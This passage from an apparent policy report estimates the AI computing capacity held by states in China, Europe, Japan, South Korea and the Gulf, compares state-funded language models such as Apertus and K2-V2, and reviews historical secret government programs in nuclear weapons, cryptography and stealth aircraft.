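A longer estimate of about eleven months is more realistic. It assumes that the run reaches 35.5% of peak performance. Zhou and colleagues, who also used LineShine, reached that level on a state machine with about 45,000 accelerators, which may have been the Zhengzhou cluster at an earlier stage. A run five times larger, which would be nearer the 2026 frontier, would take three to five years.

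Nobody has shown publicly that the cluster can train one large language model on all its cards. Peng, an executive at the chip company MetaX, says in Jiemian News' *From chips to systems* (2026) that China can broadly manage clusters of around 10,000 cards, but that keeping a network of around 100,000 stable is far harder. In July, Xataka's *China acaba de reunir 100.000 aceleradores nacionales en un superclúster* noted that Sugon had not described any job running on all 100,000 at once. By October, more than 20 applications had run on the full system, according to Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026). The ten that the article highlighted were for science and engineering, including weather and crop breeding.

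Sugon says the site has more than 13,000 nodes running close to full load and handles over 6,000 tasks at a time, according to Xataka's *Entrenar grandes modelos exige cada vez más hardware*. That averages about two nodes, or 16 cards, per task. The state could clear the machine for one frontier run, but this would displace thousands of other users.

The same article compares the heat the site produces each hour with burning 12 tons of coal, which is roughly 70 to 100 MW depending on the coal's quality. The site thus uses around twice as much power per H100-equivalent as Meta's.

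Zhengzhou is the core node of the national supercomputing internet, which the Ministry of Science and Technology oversaw. The network gives universities, institutes and small companies access to machines across the country, according to ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). By July 2026 it offered 250,000 GPU cards, according to Wu's *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou* (2026). The pool makes spare capacity easier to find, but it isn't a single cluster, because cards in different cities can't exchange data fast enough for ordinary training. Chips from different makers also need different software. In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), Gao Linli of the chip company Moore Threads complains about the cost of adapting code to each maker's chips.

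City governments have built many computing centers, often without enough customers. In early 2025 Chinese media reported that as much as 80% of the newly built capacity was idle. The market seems to have tightened since. Dong Longfei, also of Moore Threads, told China Daily in July 2026 that computing power was in short supply, although his company sells chips that would relieve the shortage. There doesn't seem to be a recent national figure for how much of the city centers' capacity is in use. Any idle capacity would help a state program only if the chips were modern and close together.

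### Too few accelerators

At the end of September 2026, China had 2,592 exaflops of "intelligent computing" capacity, 146% more than a year earlier, according to an industry ministry official quoted by Global Times. Such totals usually refer to 16-bit arithmetic. If this one does, the entire country, including its companies, had about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone had an estimated 1.7 million nine months earlier. Zhengzhou accounts for about 2% of China's total.

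The growth rate implies that China added about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in twelve months. At the start of 2026, the world's main chip designers were shipping that many every month. The ministry's figure may include old or poorly connected chips, and it presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Huawei designs the leading Chinese accelerators, called Ascend, and SMIC, a partly state-owned company, makes most of them. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Dutch company ASML, which is not allowed to sell them to China, so SMIC has to use older machines and repeat some steps. This slows production and spoils more chips. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Private analysts' estimates were several times higher.

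In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, so the planned chips would equal nearly 500,000 H100s, or about ten days of world AI chip output. Huawei may have revised the plan since.

Memory could limit output even more than SMIC does. Since December 2024, US rules have barred the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China, including by the South Korean makers. Huawei could use stock bought earlier, but when that runs out it will depend on Chinese suppliers such as CXMT, which are still learning to make high-bandwidth memory. LineShine's processors may reflect this difficulty. Jon Peddie Research reports that each has eight 4 GB memory stacks, while the stacks on an H100 hold 16 GB each. But the designers may have wanted speed more than capacity, and the maker of the memory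 isn't public.

Chip imports depend on both the American and Chinese governments. The United States began requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the faster H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Beijing has pressed companies to buy domestic chips. Neither government publishes how many Nvidia chips have arrived. Private companies that aren't on the Entity List can buy them more easily than state supercomputing centers and military universities, so import restrictions probably widen the gap between state institutes and commercial labs.

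More money would not quickly end China's chip shortage. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese governments would supply about $56 billion of that year's AI investment and the big internet companies about $24 billion, the reverse of the American pattern. China's national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its third phase in 2024. Much of this money pays for factories, which take years to increase the supply of chips.

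### Working through the companies

The Chinese party-state has more direct ways to obtain the labs' staff and machines than the US government, whose legal powers to do so are contested. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies and citizens to support intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defense mobilization allows the state to requisition private property. Companies with at least three Communist Party members are expected to have a party branch. State funds have taken stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with special rights such as a board seat.

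The state also influences companies in less formal ways. Local governments invested in Zhipu in 2025, and news reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Ordering companies to merge would be a larger step, but Beijing has often merged state-owned enterprises.

A Chinese project could therefore be "without the commercial labs" even if nearly all its researchers came from DeepSeek and Alibaba. If the leadership banned private training, it could put the same teams under a state institute and give them the Zhengzhou cluster and some of the companies' clusters. With a tenth of the country's computing at one site, and at xAI's efficiency, the project could do a training run five times the size of Grok 4's in about six and a half months. That would take more than five times as many Sugon cards as Zhengzhou has, or a smaller number of the better chips that the companies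 already own. Moving the chips would take time, but the state would face little open resistance in court or parliament.

Chinese companies, however, have mostly led the state institutes since 2021. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot made the models that the rest of the world copies and compares its own with. Government direction has sometimes slowed the companies. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. After persistent technical problems, the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

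This history doesn't show that a centralized project would fail. State institutes trailed private companies that had more good chips and could pay researchers better, and a merger could give the state both the chips and the researchers. But the state might lose the benefits of competition. DeepSeek and Moonshot chose their own methods, and a single project would have to commit to a few. That loss is hard to measure in advance and would probably grow with time, so a forced merger looks more promising for one large training run than for keeping a lead for several years.

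### Evidence of a centralized or secret project

There is no public evidence that China has merged its leading labs into one project or is training a frontier model in secret. The 2026–30 five-year plan calls for more AI computing and an integrated national network, and the government's 2026 work report made very large clusters a priority. These plans are for shared machines that many competing users can rent.

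China has a history of not publicizing its large state computers. It reportedly had two exascale machines running by 2021 and didn't submit either to the TOP500. It has only 18 systems on the November 2026 list, against 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). China almost certainly has more large systems than the list shows. LineShine was in development from 2023 but entered the list only in June 2026.

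The shortage of accelerators limits how large a secret program could be. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 200,000 Sugon cards, or 4% of China's total AI computing capacity. The state could probably hide a cluster of that size, because it controls the chip supply, the power companies and much of the press. But a gigawatt cluster would need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of the country's total, and the companies that lost that capacity would struggle to keep their services running.

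Recruiting researchers for a secret program would also leave traces. If the leadership had already gathered the best ones into such a program, Moonshot and the other private labs would probably have stopped releasing strong models, but they were still releasing them in 2026. A smaller program that took only some of the labs' staff, or that continued training their open-weight models, would be much harder to notice.

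## Public supercomputers and state-funded models in Europe, Japan and the Gulf

A Swiss university team has trained Apertus, the largest publicly known language model from a public institution outside the United States and China. Training took about 6.7×10^24 FLOP, which is 80 times the compute used for Argonne's largest language models and about 1/74 of that used for Grok 4.

Governments outside the two leading countries take four approaches to building AI. European countries share public supercomputers and fund university teams to use them. Britain has bought a supercomputer but trained very little on it. Japan and South Korea mostly pay companies to train models. State-owned firms in the Gulf buy American chips, which they can import only with a US license.

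### Europe's shared supercomputers

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body, buys supercomputers with EU and national money. Its largest, JUPITER, is at the Jülich research center in Germany. It cost €500 million, which the EU and Germany split equally, according to ITPro's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer, Jupiter, is now live*. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips (EuroHPC JU, 2025), each roughly equivalent to one H100 for training.

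At the inauguration, the center's director said that researchers could now train the most complex AI models. Grok 4's run would take the whole machine, even at the efficiency estimated for xAI's cluster:

T = 5×10^26 / (24,000 × 10^15 × 0.565) ≈ 3.7×10^7 seconds, or about 14 months.

No project gets JUPITER for nearly that long. Slides from an ECMWF workshop list 18 German and 15 European projects in the machine's early-access program. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting center, won about 1.06 million node-hours across three awards, according to its *Reaching JUPITER*. At four chips per node, that is about a week on the full machine. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), on models of human brain tissue, reports jobs of 64 to 256 chips totaling 9.4×10^22 FLOP. That is slightly more compute than either of Argonne's largest language models took, but the full machine could supply the chip-hours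 in about half a day.

The next three machines (LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain) add about 13,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the total to roughly 37,000. Another large machine, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Nearly all of this hardware serves open research. The French armed forces have a classified AI machine called Asgard, but it reportedly has only about 1,000 Nvidia chips.

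### AI factories and gigafactories

An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputer with staff and services that help companies use it for AI. By June 2026 there were 19 in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). They have funding and sites, and several already run on existing machines.

The AI gigafactories that the EU announced in February 2025 would each have at least three to four times as many chips as JUPITER, but none has a site yet.

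| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Planned projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, first phase (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size when complete | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Bids due | February 4, 2027 | December 30, 2026 |

The first-phase sizes come from the June slides, which EuroHPC JU labeled preliminary. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), published in July, confirm the full sizes. All seven together would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

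The EU has secured only the first-phase money for its AI gigafactories, about €1 billion. The remaining €4 billion depends on its 2028–34 budget, which member states have not agreed on, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. Eighteen of the 27 have promised about €3 billion in total, while others, including the Dutch government, said they had no room in their budgets, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investiască miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. Planned public support has fallen from €20 billion to €10 billion, and the call for bids opened more than half a year late, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*.

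EuroHPC JU has since postponed the deadlines more than once. In November it gave medium-size bidders until February so that governments could finish their budget procedures. The European Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027 and start construction that year, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The slides allow 18 months to set up the first phase and 12 more for the expansion. If the winners signed in mid-2027, the first phase would open around the end of 2028 and a full-size site around the end of 2029.

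Some companies are interested in AI gigafactories. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a Nordic and Baltic bid and a Spanish one that includes the government, Telefónica and Santander. But Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics. Participants quoted by Fakti.bg doubt that enough European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. They also complain that the rules split computing equally between training and running models, when customers use about 70% of it for running them.

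Even a finished gigafactory would belong to a private consortium, unlike a state cluster such as El Capitan, and governments would buy computing time on it. Public money would cover at most about a third of the cost of the computing equipment and none of the cost of buildings, staff or electricity. If governments received a matching share of the computing time, a large site would give them about 33,000 H100-equivalents, only slightly more than JUPITER has.

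The tender rules require an EU-controlled organization to lead each project and EU law to govern the data. But consortia may sign up foreign cloud companies as major customers, which would keep control of their own capacity. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, also points out that the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get them.

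### How Switzerland trained Apertus

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has one of Europe's largest public AI machines, the 10,752-chip GH200 system Alps at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) traces the decision to train the Apertus model to the launch of Alps, which gave researchers a chance to test whether public infrastructure could handle work on this scale. They also wanted to show that developers could build a large model while respecting data rights.

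The two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, led the work. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule used earlier for Trinity Large:

6 × 70×10^9 × 15×10^12 ≈ 6.3×10^24 FLOP

The developers' own figure in *Apertus* (2025) is slightly higher, at 6.74×10^24. The run took about three months and just over 6 million chip-hours, according to Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. It used up to 4,096 chips but averaged about 2,800, a quarter of the machine. The efficiency follows from those numbers:

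6.74×10^24 / (6×10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15) ≈ 31% of peak

At that efficiency instead of xAI's 56.5%, JUPITER would need more than two years for Grok 4's run, not 14 months.

Coles and colleagues describe the problems of training a model on a machine built for many kinds of science. Staff reassigned nodes from other users by hand to speed up the run. Jobs had time limits, so the training software had to save the model before each one expired and resume in the next. Preparing the text slowed the shared storage for everyone else. Large-scale web crawling from the center looked like a cyberattack to internet providers, which could have blocked addresses that unrelated projects needed. The team overcame these problems, and the center now offers some of the fixes as part of its normal service, so a second run should be easier.

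The developers released Apertus 1.5 in October 2026. They had trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens, including images and audio.

### Models from the EU

EuroLLM, a university-led project with EU funding, trained its largest model on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. The model has 22 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which works out to about 5×10^23 FLOP. Spain's state-funded ALIA has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion tokens, or roughly 2×10^24 FLOP.

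OpenEuroLLM is the EU's attempt to pool these efforts. It began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million for about 20 universities, companies and computing centers. Over the project's three years, that averages less than 0.1% of the $15–30 billion a year it would cost to match one leading lab's computing. The partners also get free supercomputer time, but they have to apply for it like other researchers. The project planned its first models for mid-2026, but the October comparison of open models in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) includes no large model from it.

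Smaller national models are also common. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Italian model that its developers call sovereign. It reports a total cost of about €500,000 and compute of 5.7×10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Apertus used. It is unclear whether the state paid for the model.

None of these models was trained with as much as 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model could pose systemic risks and applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models.

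### Scores

Xu and colleagues tested Apertus 1.5 against other open models under the same conditions, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Llama 3.3 are commercial models that anyone can download. K2-V2 comes from the UAE's Institute of Foundation Models and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM 22B | K2-V2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
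|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 76.5 | 69.0 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.1 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| MATH | 52.9 | 38.0 | 72.4 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 70.3 | 51.6 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Global-MMLU (many languages) | 66.5 | 58.2 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 69.8 | 66.3 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the two European models do only slightly better. Apertus 1.5 trails Llama 3.3, which Meta released almost two years earlier, on every test in the table. It trails the American models even on questions about Switzerland.

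The Apertus team ran these tests on its own model, so it had no reason to make the results look worse than they are. The comparison may be unfair to K2-V2, which scored only 31.1% on a test of following instructions. A model with as much knowledge as Llama 3.3 would normally score far higher, so K2-V2 may have formatted its answers in a way the testing software did not expect.

The table leaves out the closed frontier models. Their makers have reported scores above 90% on the hardest part of GPQA since late 2025, though with reasoning turned on.

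### Britain

In July 2025 the British government opened Isambard-AI in Bristol, a £225 million supercomputer with 5,448 GH200 chips. It would take about five years to repeat Grok 4's training run on this machine. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, adds about 500 H100-equivalents.

The government's Compute Roadmap, published the same month, set a target of 420 exaflops of public AI computing by 2030, twenty times as much as in 2025. Like Nvidia's figure for Equinox and Solstice, the target includes the speedup from skipping zeros in calculations. Isambard-AI has 21 exaflops on the same basis, so the target equals 20 machines of its size, or about 109,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. British computing plans have also changed abruptly. In August 2024 the newly elected government shelved £1.3 billion of projects, including a large supercomputer in Edinburgh, and revived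 the Edinburgh machine the following June.

The UK government trains almost no large models. Its AI Security Institute tests companies' models, sometimes before release, and its tools for civil servants run on commercial models. The UK-LLM project used the Isambard-AI supercomputer to improve a model's Welsh, but it started from Nvidia's open Nemotron models.

Britain has people with frontier experience because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If a ban stopped the company from training frontier models, a British program could recruit many of its researchers without asking them to move, but it would still lack a cluster for them to use.

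### Japan and South Korea

Japan's main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The older Fugaku supercomputer has no accelerators and, like LineShine in China, is slow for AI. Fugaku's peak 16-bit speed is about 2 exaflops, roughly that of 2,000 H100s. In 2024 researchers used about 14,000 of its processors to train Fugaku-LLM, a model with 13 billion parameters, using about 3×10^22 FLOP. Fugaku's successor will use Nvidia accelerators but isn't due until around 2030.

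Most of Japan's public support goes to companies. Under a program called GENIAC, which began in 2024, the economy ministry pays for part of their computing, often on commercial clouds. Preferred Networks used it to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, about 1.2×10^24 FLOP. The National Institute of Informatics, a state institute, used GENIAC support and ABCI to train a model with 172 billion parameters, called LLM-jp-3, on about 2.1 trillion tokens:

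6 × 172×10^9 × 2.1×10^12 ≈ 2.2×10^24 FLOP

The institute reported in December 2024 that the model beat GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests, two years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT with that model.

A year later, Japanese media reported that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) over five years on a new domestic AI company, with SoftBank and Preferred Networks among its backers. That would be around $1.3 billion a year, or 4 to 9% of the cost of matching one lab's computing. The plan is far larger than any single GENIAC grant, but it would create another commercial lab rather than a government one.

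South Korea runs a national contest instead. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build models that perform 95% as well as the best foreign ones, and it planned to eliminate teams until two remained. Naver, the country's largest internet company, had been eliminated by January 2026 because it reused a trained component from Alibaba's Qwen when teams had to build their models independently. The ministry later added Motif, the developer of Motif 3. SK Telecom was still in the contest, and its first entry, A.X K1, took about 2×10^24 FLOP to train.

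The Korean government lends the teams chips. In 2025 it bought about 13,000 from Nvidia, mostly Blackwells, for 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion). These are equivalent to about 28,000 H100s. Korean cloud companies run them. Hanggang, the new supercomputer at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI), has another 8,496 GH200 chips, mainly for science. Together, these give South Korea about as much computing capacity as the four largest EuroHPC machines. Most of it is newer and, unlike JUPITER's capacity, set aside for language models.

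### The Gulf

The UAE briefly came close to the frontier. In September 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, trained with about 3.8×10^24 FLOP on chips rented from Amazon. It was probably the strongest openly available model for a while, but GPT-4, released six months earlier, had used about five times as much compute. The institute has since concentrated on much smaller models.

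The Institute of Foundation Models, part of a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, has taken over the larger projects. K2-V2 was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, using 5×10^24 FLOP, and is the strongest state-funded model in the comparison above. Its successor, K2 Think V2, scored 59.6% on GPQA with reasoning on, against 30.1% for Apertus 1.5. These scores suggest that both models trail the frontier by much more than the six months David Bellamy estimated for the institute, though the newer K2-Horizon may be closer.

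Money and electricity are less of a problem in the Gulf than in Europe or Japan. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by the ruler's brother, is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster on a campus that could grow to five gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which develops an Arabic model called ALLaM and plans to have about six gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2034.

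The United States controls how many advanced AI chips Gulf countries can import. It has required licenses for these chips since October 2023, partly because it feared that the technology would reach China, and G42 cut its ties with Chinese suppliers to win American trust. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary deal under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

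Each company's allowance is equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. If G42 put its full allowance in one cluster, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about four months, faster than any public supercomputer outside the United States could. There is no public count of how many of the chips have arrived.

However, a government that buys chips under a US export license has less control over them than owners usually do. Washington can refuse the next shipment, and without it the chips will be out of date within a few years. It could also require buyers to limit training as a condition of future licenses, so a US ban on frontier training might extend to the Gulf quite easily.

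American companies will also run much of the computing capacity in the Gulf. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE. Its first 200 MW, due in 2026, would hold about 240,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice G42's own allowance. The UAE could in principle seize these chips, but it would then lose the companies' engineers, software support and spare parts, as well as access to new chips.

### The comparison

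For each country, the table counts chips controlled by state bodies or state-owned firms and excludes those that foreign companies run there. It uses Grok 4 to represent the frontier, although the largest training runs of 2026 may have been several times bigger.

| | State-controlled chips (H100-equivalents) | Largest known run (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute, as a multiple | Best GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
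| European Union | about 37,000 | 2×10^24 (ALIA) | about 220 | 32% (EuroLLM) |
| Switzerland | about 11,000 | 6.7×10^24 (Apertus) | 74 | 32% |
| United Kingdom | about 6,000 | no large run known | – | – |
| Japan | about 8,000 | 2.2×10^24 (LLM-jp-3) | about 230 | – |
| South Korea | about 37,000 | 2×10^24 (A.X K1) | about 250 | – |
| UAE | up to 88,000 licensed | 5×10^24 (K2-V2) | about 100 | 54%, or 60% with reasoning (K2 Think V2) |
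| Saudi Arabia | up to 88,000 licensed | no public figure | – | – |

A dash in the last column means Xu and colleagues did not test a model from that country, and scores from other tests would not be comparable. The Korean figure may be out of date, because the contestants' newer models could be larger than A.X K1. South Korean and Japanese models also appear to do better in their own languages than an English science test would show.

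Chip counts explain surprisingly little of the ranking. Switzerland has less than a third as many chips as the EU but did a training run three times as large.

### Why these models trail

Much of the gap comes from how governments use their machines. A nine-month training run on the whole of JUPITER, at xAI's efficiency, would deliver about 3.2×10^26 FLOP. That is nearly 50 times the compute used to train Apertus and more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. Nobody has been allocated close to that much time. Governments funded JUPITER so that thousands of scientists could use it, and a nine-month run on the whole machine would stop their work.

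Apertus trails Llama 3.3 by 11 points on MMLU and 26 on GPQA, although both models have 70 billion parameters and were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Compute can't explain the gap, since Meta reported using 7 million chip-hours, barely more than the Swiss used. Meta had a larger team, earlier models to learn from and far more room for experiments. Apertus 1.5 had a core team of 23 and more than 90 other contributors, well below the 300 to 500 people estimated earlier for a state team. Many academics also have to teach or finish their degrees.

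Apertus also follows unusually strict data rules. The developers use only openly available, permissively licensed text and remove personal information. If a website now tells AI crawlers to stay away, they also leave out copies of it from older archives. These rules probably weaken the model only slightly. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, several of whom worked on Apertus, found in a 2025 experiment that respecting such opt-outs hardly affected a model's general knowledge, though it hurt performance in specialized fields such as biomedicine. Japan's experience also suggests that strict data rules are not the main obstacle, because its copyright law lets developers train on almost any text, yet its state-funded models still trail the leading models.

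Some of the gap is deliberate. Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages, so less of its training goes to the English text that raises scores on most tests. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 52.3% on the team's multilingual tests, ahead of K2-V2 at 49.0% and close to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 53.6%. Researchers can also inspect its data and training code, which no frontier lab allows. A government that wanted secrecy or military capability could drop the data rules and most of the languages. It would then have to find out how much of the remaining gap came from a lack of know-how.

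### What a pooled effort could reach

The public machines of the EU, Switzerland, Britain, Japan and South Korea add up to about 99,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as the four US laboratory machines. If they formed a single cluster, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three and a half months. But they are in at least nine cities on two continents and use chips from four makers. Google has trained models across several data centers, but it has its own fast links between them. Pooling the public machines would therefore help mainly with experiments, synthetic data and testing, and the final training run would go to JUPITER.

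Governments would achieve more by pooling their money. The EU expects €30 billion to pay for 600,000 H100-equivalents at its seven gigafactories, or about €50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the planned €10 billion of public money would buy about 200,000 on its own, roughly the number that trained Grok 4 in under two months, and governments would control all of the computing time. A site that size would need about 180 MW of IT power, far less than the gigawatt cluster in the earlier schedule.

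The EU's rules make it hard to concentrate public money on one site. Each government's pledge must go to a site in a named country, usually its own, and the call for proposals spreads the money over up to seven projects. Governments that can barely fund a site at home are unlikely to pay for one in Germany or France, especially if they doubt they would get their share of the computing time. Most of the EU's public researchers also work on small national projects, which would have to stop or merge for a joint effort.

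Gulf money could make up for European governments' reluctance to spend, and the UAE already has the best of the state-funded models. But the United States attached conditions to the Gulf firms' chips, and any new European cluster would need chips from Nvidia or AMD. A pooled program outside the United States could therefore do without American labs only as long as the US government kept letting it buy American chips.

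## When secret government research has led the open frontier and when it has trailed

Most of the state-funded models described so far came from open programs with small budgets, so they are weak evidence of what a secret, well-funded program could do. In other fields, some secret, well-funded government programs stayed ahead of everyone else for decades, while others fell behind companies that the government had helped to start.

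### The atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and soon published the result, so physicists in several countries knew that a bomb might be possible. The US Army took charge of the American effort, the Manhattan Project, in 1942 and tested the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls what followed a "brief period of US nuclear monopoly", which ended with the Soviet test of August 1949.

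The United States led in developing the atomic bomb because it had brought together American, British and refugee European physicists, and because it was the only country that could afford enormous uranium and plutonium factories in wartime. No private customer wanted what those factories made. Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Secrecy contributed less to the lead than these advantages did. American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, and by 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that their papers had disappeared from the journals and warned Stalin that this suggested a bomb project. Spies inside the project, including Klaus Fuchs, then passed on the design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American one.

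The government also relied on private industry for the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, and Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and wanted to spare the armed forces the trouble of distributing so many keys. Ellis, in *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*, recalls that he proved in January 1970 that people could do without a shared key, at least in theory. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns the message M into the coded text C:

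C = M^N mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With the primes 5 and 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 2^35 mod 35 = 18. To undo this, the reader needs P and Q. When these primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to work them out from N in a reasonable time.

Three researchers at MIT wrote up nearly the same method in April 1977. Their version, RSA, allows a choice of exponent, whereas Cocks always used N. GCHQ was thus almost three and a half years ahead on the practical method. It was more than six years ahead on the general idea, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented openly in June 1976. GCHQ's documented lead on a related way of agreeing on a key was only three months. Malcolm Williamson wrote up his scheme in August 1976 and Diffie and Hellman published theirs in November, though Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

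GCHQ did less with the discovery than outsiders did. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that the British never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. He also says they didn't see their method as a solution to the problem of managing keys, which is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account of how his work began. GCHQ disclosed the work only in 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. By then the open versions were in use across the internet.

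The longest known lead in this field concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM knew by 1974 of an attack called differential cryptanalysis. Outside researchers published it in 1990, 16 years later.

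In this attack, a codebreaker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher combines each message with secret key bits by XOR, an operation (written ⊕) that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The key k then cancels out of the difference between the messages a and b:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

A codebreaker can follow the difference between two messages through a cipher without knowing the key, and some output differences are more common than others. IBM chose the lookup tables in DES so that no output difference would arise from more than 8 of the 32 possible input pairs with a given difference. Each table the difference passes through therefore cuts the chance of a predicted result to a quarter or less of what it was. Breaking DES this way took about 1.6×10^14 chosen messages. Breaking an early version of FEAL, a cipher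 from the Japanese company NTT, took only eight.

IBM kept the attack secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), because publishing it would have helped other countries' codebreakers and weakened the American advantage. Few outsiders could have found it. The government's first public request for a cipher, in May 1973, drew few responses, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyze IBM's submission, but that overlooks IBM's own team.

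Twenty years later there was a large civilian research community, and the NSA did worse. In April 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let police with a warrant listen in. Each call began with a 128-bit field containing a copy of the call's key, encrypted so that the government could recover it. The receiving chip would not work until it got a valid field. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the check relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. By trying random fields until the chip accepted one, a caller could use the strong encryption and leave the police with a useless key.

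Blaze wrote up the flaw in the Clipper chip's key escrow system in April 1994, a year after the chip was announced. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that the NSA designed the system in a hurry after learning that AT&T planned to sell an encrypted phone device. The cipher inside the chip held up much better. The NSA published it in 1998, and nobody has publicly reported a practical way to break the full version. The agency had given Blaze the test device and let him publish his findings. A fully secret program wouldn't have done that, and its flaw might have survived.

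### Stealth aircraft and spy satellites

Lockheed flew its first stealth prototype in December 1977, and the US Air Force had stealth attack aircraft in service by 1983 but didn't acknowledge them until 1988. Russia first flew a stealth fighter in 2010 and China in 2011, more than 30 years after Lockheed's prototype. The American lead came from money, engineering and a customer who wanted stealth aircraft. The underlying theory was public. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a way to calculate how edges scatter radio waves, and Lockheed used it to shape the aircraft.

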